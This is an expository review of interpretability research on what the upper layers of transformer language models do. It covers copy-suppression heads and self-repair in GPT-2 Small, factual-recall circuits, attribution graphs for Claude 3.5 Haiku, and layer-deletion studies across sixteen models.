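The prediction that the logit lens reads out just before L10H7 largely determines where that head attends. So at this depth, a later component uses the same intermediate prediction that an observer can extract. But when McDougall and colleagues edited the "Mary" direction in the inputs to the late heads on the name task, they found that this direction accounted for only part of the name movers' influence on the negative heads.

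L10H7 also raises the entropy of the output and reduces the model's overconfidence, while most heads in GPT-2 Small do the opposite. It lowers the logit of one particular token, which can change the tokens' ranking, rather than simply flattening the distribution as the entropy neurons mentioned earlier can. On the name task, the negative heads lower the logit of "Mary", but "Mary" remains the top prediction. After "All's fair in love and", the same mechanism can help "war" overtake "love".

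"Amplification" therefore describes only a small part of what the late heads do here. L9H6 and L9H9 raise the logit for "Mary", and L10H7 and L11H10 partly reverse that increase. L10H0 comes closest to amplifying an earlier prediction, since it raises the logit further after the layer 9 heads.

It is less clear why a model would learn to suppress its own predictions. One theory is that copying heads form first and copy too much, so training then adds heads that correct them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found this order in a model with 160 million parameters. On a similar task with names, a group of copying heads was already doing harm at training step 1,800, while the suppressing heads didn't help reliably until step 6,000. If so, better calibration could be a side effect of the correction. In small transformers trained to sort lists, *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*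 found that copy-suppressing heads slightly raised confidence rather than lowering it. Those heads work in parallel with the copying heads and can't respond to their output, so they can't be correcting it the way L10H7 does.

A negative contribution to a token's logit is weak evidence of suppression on its own. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that thousands of components lower the logit of every token in every context. Their total negative contribution was similar for a token that narrowly lost and one that was never a serious candidate. The evidence that L10H7 suppresses tokens is stronger because its attention depends on which token the model is about to predict.

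### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than expected if those heads write the answer. Other heads in the last three layers had made up most of the loss. Leaving out heads already in another class, the researchers labelled the eight that contributed most after the removal "backup name movers". L10H7 also changed, and now slightly favoured "Mary".

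McDougall and colleagues found two mechanisms behind this self-repair. When the name movers stop promoting "Mary", the negative heads suppress the name less, which accounted for 39% of the repair. The backup heads also attend more to "Mary" and copy it, because the name movers' output no longer draws their attention away from the name.

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so could train the rest to compensate. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ruled out dropout as a general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they measured each layer's importance by its direct contribution to the top token's logit and by the fall in that logit when they replaced the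 layer's output with its output from another prompt. The fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, because the replacement also disturbs every later layer that depends on the output, but it was smaller for most prompts and layers.

In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more. The late MLPs, which often lowered the logit of the most probable token in the intact model, lowered it less after the replacement. The effect was strongest at middle layers, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

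*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* looked for the same thing with single heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. It defines self-repair as

self-repair = change in the token's logit − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair was widespread in the later layers but incomplete, and it varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the correct token's logit rose when the head was removed.

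Some of this repair comes from the final normalisation, without any other head or neuron responding. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream a little, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If the correct token has a logit of 15, with 0.5 of it from the head, and the divisor shrinks by about 2%, the scaling alone restores about 0.3. Normalisation was roughly estimated to make up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Another part of the repair came from small sets of neurons in the last MLP, which may be related to the suppression neurons that other researchers have found. If a head adds 1 to a logit and these neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes their response, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

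This makes ablation a poor guide to how much a late layer does, since a model may keep working without a layer that had been writing the answer. Ablation alone would attribute a twentieth of GPT-2's preference for "Mary" to the three name movers, although they are its main direct source in the intact model. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different set-up and found that removing the name movers reduced a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

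*Explorations of Self-Repair* notes, from informal observation, that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so ablation may understate the work of late heads more than that of the early heads they depend on. The paper also gives evidence that name movers and backup heads are less distinct than you would expect from their labels. On ordinary text, the backup heads sometimes move names without any ablation, and on this task they begin to do so when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

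### Whether backup heads switch on

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the name movers fail. Their method ranks each head by how much more its removal matters once the name movers are gone. It scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

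Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. Instead of removing L9H6 and L9H9, they shifted the two heads' outputs by degrees towards the values for the same sentence with the names exchanged. Call the remaining strength of the original signal λ. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the heads no longer favour either name, and −1 when they favour the wrong one. A later head's support for the correct name then followed a straight line:

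support = own contribution + γ × λ

Seven of the ten heads tested in layers 10 and 11 followed the line, all with a negative γ. Ahmad and colleagues call these heads counterweights, because they support the correct name less when the layer 9 heads support it more. If a head responded only to a failure, its output would stay flat until the signal got weak enough and then rise. L10H7 was by far the strongest counterweight, with a γ of −0.89, and the next strongest had −0.13.

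The two accounts can be reconciled, because a head can appear dormant and then act as a backup while following the same rule. If a head's own contribution is 0.1 and its γ is −0.1, the two cancel in the intact model, so removing the head does nothing. If an experimenter removes the name movers' signal, λ falls to 0 and the head contributes 0.1. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* also found a graded response in Pythia 410M. As the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the context, one at a time, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell towards zero.

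The line is less certain than the gradual response. Ahmad and colleagues checked it only at strengths between those they had used to fit it, so another smooth curve might fit equally well, and the GPT-2 test covers only ten heads on one task. Their result does change the interpretation of L10H0, the name mover that seemed to amplify an earlier prediction. Its γ was also negative (−0.05), so it adds to the logit of "Mary", but slightly less when the layer 9 heads have already added more.

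Components also oppose one another in ordinary runs, without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so its negative heads are not an instance of this pattern. Where the pattern does occur, it is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, so the upper layers are not the only ones that correct earlier layers.

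## The circuits that recall a fact

The name circuit in GPT-2 Small copies its answer from the prompt. A model that continues "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple" has nothing to copy, so the answer must come from its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how this happens in the 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer open model GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly. Each prompt gives a subject ("Beats Music") and a relation ("is owned by"), and the model supplies the attribute ("Apple"), or at least its first token.

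They found three steps:

1. Early MLPs add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token.
2. Attention brings the relation to the last position in the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute from the subject's vector and write it at the last position.

### Blocking attention

Only attention moves information between positions, so Geva and colleagues blocked attention between chosen positions at different depths and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. They blocked it in nine neighbouring layers at a time (five in GPT-J) by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero.

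Blocking the last position's attention to the non-subject tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45% in the earlier layers. Blocking its attention to the subject tokens lowered the probability by up to 60% in the middle and upper layers. Subject information arrived at the same depth whether the subject came before or after the relation in the sentence, so word order doesn't explain why relation information arrives first. Part of the 60% drop occurred because these models rely on attention to the first token of a prompt, regardless of its content, and the subject often comes first. When the researchers left the first token connected, the largest drop was 40%, but relation information still arrived in earlier layers than subject information.

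Geva and colleagues then used the logit lens to see what the subject's vector contained by that depth. At layer 40 of GPT-2, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "3" and "2", which could follow it in a sequel's title. They also included "Marvel", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark", which are mostly facts about the subject and poor guesses at the next word. So the lens can show information that later positions will use, as well as predictions of the next word.

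To measure this, the researchers took the top 50 tokens and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share approached 50% in the upper layers, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's embeddings in GPT-2. Zeroing ten consecutive early MLPs cut the share at layer 40 by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers cut it by less than 30%. Zeroing either kind of layer can do damage of its own, so the difference between the two drops is better evidence than the 88% alone.

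### Extracting one attribute

To say who owns Beats Music, the model must still pick out the owner from a vector that contains dozens of facts about the company. Geva and colleagues decoded what each attention layer wrote at the last position, and counted an "extraction event" whenever the top decoded token was the model's final answer. In GPT-2, 68.2% of prompts had at least one such event. This fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject.

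At these events, the answer ranked on average about 1,000th in the subject's own decoded vector, so the heads were doing more than passing on whatever was most prominent there. Some of them seem to store facts themselves. For example, the weights of one head in layer 37 map "iPod" to "Apple". The researchers found such a link between a token of the subject and the answer for 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2. The links were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Unlike the name movers in the previous circuit, which copy the token they attend to, these heads turn one token into another.

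So in this task the upper half of GPT-2 plays a large part in choosing the answer. Some of this may still be amplification, since about two attention layers per prompt wrote the answer on average, and the second would add to a logit that the first had already raised. Geva and colleagues compared the answer's rank with the subject's vector, not with the running prediction at the last position, so their figures don't show how often a head changed the top token there.

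Models differ in which components they use to recall facts. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs are important for recall in GPT-style models, but found that Qwen-based models rely more on attention.

### How an MLP promotes tokens

MLPs can also write an answer at the last position. Since an MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, it is possible to calculate what each neuron does to the intermediate prediction. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, did this for two language models. Let m be a neuron's value on the present prompt, v its output weights, and e(w) the unembedding column for token w. Leaving aside the final normalisation, adding the neuron's output to the stream h gives

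p(w) ∝ exp( e(w) · h ) × exp( m × e(w) · v )

The first factor comes from what was already in the stream, and the second is the neuron's effect. Training fixes e(w) · v, so each neuron ranks the whole vocabulary the same way for every prompt, and m determines how strongly it applies that ranking. If e(w) · v is 0.5 and m is 2, the neuron multiplies the token's share by about 2.7 before the softmax rescales the total to 1.

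Graduate students took a sample of neurons and looked for themes among the 30 tokens each neuron promoted most. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". In GPT-2 Small, 37% of the tokens fitted a theme, compared with 16% for random vectors. The output of a whole MLP was much harder to interpret, with only 11.8% of its top tokens fitting a theme once the researchers excluded punctuation and very common words.

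By the same test of extraction, MLPs wrote the answer for only 31.3% of prompts. But the test may undercount them, because an MLP can raise the logit of "Apple" a lot without making it the top token of its combined output. This makes it harder to compare the roles of attention and MLPs in factual recall.

The 2022 study also examined how tokens gain and lose first place in the model's predictions, using a 24-layer GPT-2 and 2,000 Wikipedia passages. When an MLP moved the model's eventual answer into first place for good, the ten strongest neurons each added 1.3 to its logit on average, and the strongest added 8.5. When a token lost first place, the average effect on its logit was close to zero. MLPs therefore seem to re-rank tokens mainly by promoting a rival rather than by pushing the leader down.

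### From "Poland" to "Warsaw"

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found a case where an MLP appears to look up the answer. They gave GPT-2 Medium a prompt containing a question about the capital of Somalia, the answer "Mogadishu", and then a question about the capital of Poland. The table shows the logit lens's top token at the last position for this prompt and two variants. GPT-2 Medium's 24 layers are numbered from 0, and "St" is a word fragment.

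| Layers | One worked example | Answer also stated in the prompt | No worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | St | St | The |
| 15 | Poland | St | The |
| 16–17 | Poland | Warsaw | The |
| 18 | Poland | Warsaw | Poland |
| 19–22 | Warsaw | Warsaw | Poland |
| 23 | Warsaw | Warsaw | The |

In one worked example, the prediction passes through three stages. In *argument formation*, the residual stream comes to represent the subject of the question, here "Poland". In *function application*, an update turns the argument into the answer. The top token was still "Poland" after the attention part of layer 19, and the MLP in the same layer changed it to "Warsaw". In *saturation*, the top token stays the same for the remaining layers. Merullo and colleagues saw this pattern at similar relative depths in six models with 124 million to 176 billion parameters, and it was clearer in the larger models.

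The lens's output at layer 18, "Poland", is the input to a lookup, and the layer that performs the lookup replaces it. It would be a mistake to read "Poland" as the model's provisional guess at the capital.

To test whether the MLP's output really means something like "capital of", the researchers saved that vector from one prompt and inserted it into unrelated ones. A typical prompt was "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which the model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of the late MLPs, from layer 18 onwards, with the saved vector, the top token became "Beijing". In outline:

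Poland + vector ≈ Warsaw

China + vector ≈ Beijing

This resembles word2vec, an older method of representing words as vectors, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen".

The transplant moved the right capital from about 10th place to 3rd on average, but into first place in only 21.3% of cases. A vector for capitalising words succeeded 53.5% of the time, and one for forming the past tense 7.8%. The transplant had no real effect for about 37% of the capitals, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to the model's weak knowledge of less common countries. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) suggests another possible reason. It argues that this kind of arithmetic works only in the part of the stream that represents meaning, because much of the rest holds unrelated information such as spelling.

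The switch to "Warsaw" may also be more gradual than it looks in the table. Inserting the vector at a single layer raised the right answer's rank, but not to first place, and the effect was about the same at any layer from 18 onwards. Merullo and colleagues think that several layers in a row make similar updates. Because the top token switches at a single layer even if the logits change gradually, an abrupt switch in the lens's output is weaker evidence for a circuit at that depth than it first appears.

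The finding has other limits. The pattern appeared for relations that pair each input with its own output, such as countries and capitals, but not when several inputs share an output, as Argentina and Mexico share Spanish. In GPT-J, the transplant worked well for capitalising words but only weakly for capitals and past tenses. When the prompt already contains the answer, as in the table's third column, the argument stage disappears and the late MLPs matter much less. Removing 24 MLPs from the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM lowered accuracy on a colour-naming task by 17% when the model could copy the colour from the prompt. When it also had to capitalise the word, accuracy fell to 1%.

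It isn't clear how this mechanism relates to the way attention heads extract attributes. Merullo and colleagues speculate that heads sometimes copy the subject to the last position before early MLPs have added the relevant facts to it, so a later MLP has to look them up there.

### What happens after saturation

Of the three stages, saturation fits the sharpening view best, since the top token no longer changes. It was also common in the 2,000 Wikipedia passages, where Geva and colleagues found 1,579 cases in which an MLP before the last layer made the final answer the top token and no later layer changed it. But in the Poland example, saturation covers only the last four of 24 layers, after an upper layer has already changed the answer.

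A top token that stays the same is as consistent with a flatter probability distribution as with a sharper one. In the last two layers of the same GPT-2 model, some of the strongest neurons pushed the top token down, while others promoted rare, unlikely tokens. The researchers suggest that these neurons pass the prediction on without changing its top tokens, but these changes would make the model less confident.

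An observer also can't tell from a middle layer that saturation has begun. Without a worked example, GPT-2 Medium answers the Poland question with a full sentence, so its next token is "The". The lens showed "Poland" at every layer from 18 to 22, which looked just like a settled prediction, but "The" replaced it in the last layer.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Some questions require two facts in sequence. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could identify Texas first and then its capital, or it could have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that the model uses both methods.

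They used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. The method has four steps:

1. Train a "cross-layer transcoder" to imitate the model's MLPs. It consists of artificial neurons called features, 30 million of them for Haiku. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises having many active features, so only about 235 are active on a typical token.
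2. For one prompt, replace the MLPs with these features. Fix the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at the values they had in the original model, and add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. With the attention and normalisation fixed, this is just the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of these contributions.
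4. Remove the parts that have little influence on the output, and group features with similar roles by hand.

In the Dallas graph, the features for "Dallas" activate a group of Texas features, which respond to various contexts involving the state. None is specific to Dallas or Austin. In parallel, the word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities in general. Both groups raise the logit of "Austin" directly and also activate "say Austin" features, which raise it further. One of the "say Austin" features normally responds to landmarks in central Texas, but its main effect on this prompt is to promote the token "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "say Austin", which would be the memorised shortcut.

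The "say Austin" features come closest to fitting the idea that upper layers amplify earlier predictions, because they add to a logit that the middle features are already raising. But the middle features represent a state and a type of answer, which must be combined to get "Austin". *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), a smaller study of similar prompts, found a comparable division by depth. Features that still worked when the city or state changed were at layer 6.3 on average, while those that promoted a particular output token were at layer 16.4.

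The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* by intervening on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features turned off the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. Haiku then predicted other state capitals, with probabilities of 34% for Albany and 33% for Sacramento. In a second test, they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Swapping in features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople". Some of the swaps to places other than US states needed a stronger intervention.

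These swaps are good evidence that Haiku uses the intermediate state and that later layers can find the capital of whichever state they receive. They don't show how much the original answer depended on "Texas" and how much on the shortcut, because a strong enough artificial signal could override both.

### How faithful the replacement model is

With its error terms included, the replacement model is constructed to give exactly the same output as the original on the prompt under study, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way. Without the error terms, the best transcoder for a smaller 18-layer model matched the original's top token on 50% of test prompts. The test used prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, nearly twice the 11.5% for the smaller model.

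They also made the same small changes in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The individual steps in a graph are therefore more reliable than a long chain of them, and the change in Haiku's final answer after a swap is stronger evidence than the graph alone. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt.

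Fixing the attention weights also hides why heads attend where they do. If a prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows only that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier one. For factual recall, a graph can show an attribute moving from the subject to the last position, but not how the relation directs a head's attention to the subject. The 18-layer model's graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" contains direct connections from the "Michael Jordan" features to "basketball" that pass only through attention heads, which agrees with the earlier finding that heads often extract the attribute.

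Cross-layer features may also make a computation look as if it has fewer steps than it does. In a toy model whose true circuit was known, *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful* found that these features could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps. This error would tend to turn two steps into one, so for the Dallas prompt it casts more doubt on the shortcut than on the route through Texas.

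The same property makes these graphs poorly suited to measuring amplification. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged them into features at layer 1. It also hid a loop in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features kept reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the graph omits much of what its later layers do. Per-layer transcoders keep such chains visible. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that the first release of an open-source library for attribution graphs used them and supported Gemma 2 2B and a small Llama model.

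## Deleting, swapping and repeating layers in sixteen models

An attribution graph describes a single prompt in detail, but researchers can also study depth by damaging a whole layer and averaging the effect over a large amount of text. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2025) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then looked for related patterns in 16 models from five families (GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2) with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, which revises a 2024 preprint, proposes that all these models work in four stages. The preprint called the last stage "residual sharpening".

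### Removing or moving one layer

Deleting a layer removes its addition to the residual stream, so the next layer receives h(l) unchanged. In a swap, two neighbouring layers run in reverse order, so each receives an input it never received in training. Lad and colleagues didn't retrain the models after either change. They ran each model on a million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, once for every layer.

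The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm. The models were most sensitive to changes in the first and last layers, and removing or moving the final layer broke them.

Deleting a layer could lower accuracy because the model loses re-ranking that the layer normally does, or because the later layers receive a different stream and so make different additions. Deletion alone doesn't separate these causes. If the later layers' additions stayed the same, deleting a layer that only sharpened or flattened the prediction wouldn't change the top token, so any lost accuracy would come from lost re-ranking.

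Without its last layer, a model outputs exactly what the logit lens would show just before that layer, and on some models the lens fails only because of a mismatch in coordinates. So a model that breaks without its last layer may have lost computation that helps form the prediction, or only the step that converts a finished prediction into a form the unembedding can use.

Belrose and colleagues also deleted single layers, but got a different result at the top of the network. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other caused a "nearly imperceptible" rise in perplexity. The disagreement likely comes from a difference between the models, given how much logit lens results vary from one model to another. The choice of measure doesn't explain it, since perplexity responds to changes in confidence as well as in ranking and should have been the more sensitive of the two.

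Deleting a layer can have little effect even when the layer does a lot. Self-repair can hide the loss, as it did for the name movers in GPT-2 Small. Cancellation between layers can also make the effect smaller. Patrawala and colleagues found that neighbouring layers in five of seven model families partly undo each other's work. Suppose layer 21 cancels half of what layer 20 writes, in response to it. Deleting layer 20 then removes the cancellation too, so the net change is only half of what layer 20 wrote.

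### The four proposed stages

The different sensitivity of early, middle and late layers led Lad and colleagues to propose the stages in this table. The depths are approximate.

| Stage | Rough depth | Proposed work | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Combine nearby tokens into words and phrases | Heads that join the pieces of a word; heavy damage from deletion |
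| Feature engineering | Rest of the first half | Build up features of meaning and context | Word-meaning probes; little damage from deletion or swapping |
| Prediction ensembling | Second half, until near the end | Turn those features into candidate next tokens | Growing numbers of prediction neurons; falling KL divergence |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Suppress irrelevant features and set the final probabilities | Many suppression neurons; large MLP outputs; changes in entropy |

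Detokenization is necessary because a tokenizer often splits a word into several pieces, and the embedding of the last piece contains no information about the others. To find heads that join the pieces, Lad and colleagues compared two sets of 16-token sequences. In one set, the last four tokens formed a single word. A head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B attended from the word's last token most strongly to its first, a pattern missing in the other set. Such heads were more common in the first half of the models. They show that early layers can join the pieces of a word, but not that deleting the first layer is so damaging because it prevents this.

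For the second stage, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, to tell whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" means different things in "river bank" and "savings bank". Accuracy rose gradually, peaked around the middle layers and then fell. The fall fits the idea that later layers turn meaning into a prediction, but it could also occur if those layers still held the information about meaning in a form that the probes read less well.

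The most direct evidence for a change halfway up the network comes from layers' outputs after a swap. In Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues compared each moved component's output with three others: its own output in its usual place, the usual output of the layer it replaced, and its new neighbour's output. In the layers they assign to feature engineering, the output of an MLP that ran one place early was closest to the replaced layer's usual output. This is good evidence for iterative inference, since it suggests that an MLP responds to what is still missing from the current estimate.

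From about halfway through both models, however, a moved MLP produced much the same output as in its usual place, and that output was nearly at right angles to those of the other two layers. Lad and colleagues conclude that these later MLPs are highly specialised. If the upper layers all amplified one existing distribution, neighbouring MLPs should push the stream in similar directions, but they mostly don't. They could still promote the same top token, because its direction may be only a small part of each MLP's output.

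In the later half of Pythia 1.4B, the attention heads' outputs became dissimilar, while in GPT-2 XL they became more interchangeable. The two models are about the same size, but GPT-2 XL has more layers, which would let it change the prediction in smaller and more redundant steps. OpenAI also trained it with dropout, which is another possible explanation. Lad and colleagues couldn't separate the two.

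### Prediction and suppression neurons

An MLP neuron's output weights, multiplied by the unembedding, give its fixed effect on every token's logit. Lad and colleagues classified neurons by the shape of this set of effects, using two standard statistics. With μ as the mean and σ as the standard deviation, they are

skew = average of ((effect − μ) / σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((effect − μ) / σ)⁴

A *prediction neuron* affects a few tokens far more than the rest (high kurtosis), and these extreme effects are mostly increases (positive skew). A *suppression neuron* also has high kurtosis, but its extreme effects are mostly decreases (negative skew).

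For example, suppose a neuron raises the logits of 50 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary by 1 and doesn't change the other 50,207. Its effects have a skew of about 32 and a kurtosis of about 1,000, compared with 0 and 3 for a bell curve. If it lowered those 50 logits instead, the kurtosis would be the same and the skew would be −32. Real neurons also have small effects on most other tokens, so their skew and kurtosis are less extreme.

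In the 11 GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, prediction neurons appeared from around the middle layers. Their share of each layer peaked about 85% of the way through the model and then fell, while suppression neurons became more common and outnumbered them in the last few layers. The shares were highest in the Phi models, where prediction neurons made up nearly 15% of a layer and suppression neurons 25%. These shares are five to eight times those in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia.

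The KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final output began to fall quickly at about the depth where prediction neurons became common. It fell more steeply and smoothly in the GPT-2 and Phi models than in Pythia. Lad and colleagues link this difference to the greater number of prediction neurons in GPT-2 and Phi. Phi-1 had fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, and its divergence fell more slowly.

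This is a correlation across depth and between a handful of models. Some of the fall in divergence may also come from the vectors moving into coordinates that the lens can read. At around 90% of the depth, where prediction neurons were already becoming rarer, the divergence kept falling, sometimes faster. Something else must be moving the prediction there, which is why the researchers proposed a separate final stage.

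They called the third stage "ensembling" because many neurons seem to jointly predict the next token. To test this, they trained probes to tell whether the next token was "ing" after 24 tokens of context, using the values of 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. Probes on groups of neurons did better than any probe on a single neuron, and groups of prediction neurons sometimes did better than the model itself. The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and were about as accurate as the model.

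The advantage of a group over single neurons is weak evidence for voting, because a probe usually improves with more inputs. The probe also beat the model, but it had an easier task, since it chose between two classes it had been trained to separate while the model had to choose from its full vocabulary. Still, the result shows that information about the next token is spread over many neurons, and that neurons which lower logits carry as much of it as those which raise them.

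The labels describe a neuron's weights, but what the neuron does on a prompt also depends on the sign of its value. In GPT-2, neuron values are either positive or only slightly negative, so a prediction neuron mostly raises the logits of its tokens. Llama and Qwen use gated MLPs, in which a neuron's value is a product of two numbers and can be strongly negative, in which case a prediction neuron lowers those logits. Counting neurons by the shape of their weights is therefore less informative about these newer models.

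### Sharpening or calibration

Despite the name "residual sharpening", the logit lens often doesn't show a drop in entropy. In some models, including Pythia, the entropy of the intermediate prediction sometimes rises in the final layers. Lad and colleagues interpret this as the model toning down overconfident predictions. A suppression neuron can sharpen the distribution by lowering the logits of the runners-up, or flatten it by lowering the top token's logit, which changes the answer if the logit falls far enough.

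The version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 accordingly renames the fourth stage "residual calibration". Its abstract also calls the four stages a "hypothesis", whereas the preprint called them a "framework". The new name for the fourth stage is better because it doesn't imply that confidence goes up. The name still leaves out re-ranking, although the paper cites earlier work in which models switched from a correct token to a wrong one in the final layers.

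MLP outputs also had the largest norms near the final layers in all 16 models, which Lad and colleagues interpret as a sign of large changes to the residual stream. But the norm of the stream grows with depth, so a larger MLP output doesn't necessarily change the stream's direction more.

In GPT-2, attention becomes prominent again in the last few layers, contrary to the general trend from attention-heavy early layers to MLP-heavy late ones. The researchers speculate that this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. The name movers and copy-suppression head of GPT-2 Small are in those last layers, so other models may not finish their predictions in the same way.

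### Running later layers twice

If upper layers amplify a prediction, running them a second time should amplify it more. Lad and colleagues repeated blocks of three or five consecutive layers, starting at different depths, and measured the entropy of the final output. Repeating a block of five in the later half of a model lowered the entropy. The experiment is the closest they come to a direct test of the sharpening view, since it changes the amount of late processing and measures the effect on confidence.

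The result shows that these blocks can make the output more concentrated. But a block that changes the answer can do that too. Suppose token B leads token A by 0.5 logits and a block of layers adds 2 to A's logit each time it runs:

| | A's lead over B (logits) | Top token | Probability of A | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the block | −0.5 | B | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| After one run | 1.5 | A | 0.82 | 0.48 |
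| After two runs | 3.5 | A | 0.97 | 0.13 |

The block re-ranks the tokens on its first run and sharpens the result on its second. An experimenter who compared the normal model's entropy with that of the repeated-block model would see only the drop from 0.48 to 0.13, which reflects the second run and gives no information about what the block did on the first.

Entropy also falls when a model becomes more confident in a wrong token. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check how often the repeated block changed the top token, and whether the block had already changed it on its first run. Even then, the block might act differently on its second run, because its input is a state it never received in training.

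### What the averages hide

The boundaries between the stages come from trends averaged over many tokens, which Lad and colleagues acknowledge may hide different behaviour for particular kinds of token. Suppose half the tokens in a text reach their final prediction abruptly at 60% of the depth and the other half at 90%. On average, predictions would appear to form in two steps, even though each one forms in a single step. If the depths were more widely spread, predictions would appear to be refined smoothly.

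The stages overlap as well. Prediction neurons are already present around the middle layers and remain after suppression neurons outnumber them, so the last layers can still introduce a new candidate while suppressing others. The boundary at 85–90% of the depth marks only a change in the balance between the two kinds of neurons.

Individual circuits fit the outline fairly well. GPT-2 Medium changed "Poland" to "Warsaw" in the MLP of its 20th layer out of 24, at 83% of its depth, close to where prediction neurons are most common. The first name movers in GPT-2 Small are at the same relative depth, but they are attention heads, so counting neurons would miss them. In both cases the third stage includes the step that puts the answer in first place, so it would be wrong to describe the whole upper half as sharpening.

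### Other ways to divide the layers

Other researchers have divided the layers differently, partly because they measured different things. In *CAST*, Fu, Liao and colleagues (2025) estimated the linear map that best turns one layer's vectors into the next layer's, then counted the directions it preserves to a significant degree (its "effective rank"). A low effective rank means the map compresses the information into fewer dimensions.

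In GPT-2 Small, whose vectors have 768 dimensions, the effective rank was between 683 and 740 in the first three layers. It dropped to 323 in the fourth, then rose with each layer to 756 in the last. Fu and colleagues describe three phases: feature extraction, compression and specialisation. A separate comparison of how similar the layers' vectors are also gave three groups.

The rank drops abruptly at the fourth layer and then rises steadily, so no comparable change marks the start of the last phase. The paper's table gives each layer a role, such as "syntax analysis" or "output prep", but Fu and colleagues took these roles from earlier studies and didn't test them. They did find that a linear map fit the late layers less and less well, with the largest share of the output left unexplained in the last layer. This is mild evidence against the idea that late layers all apply much the same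 simple adjustment to every prompt.

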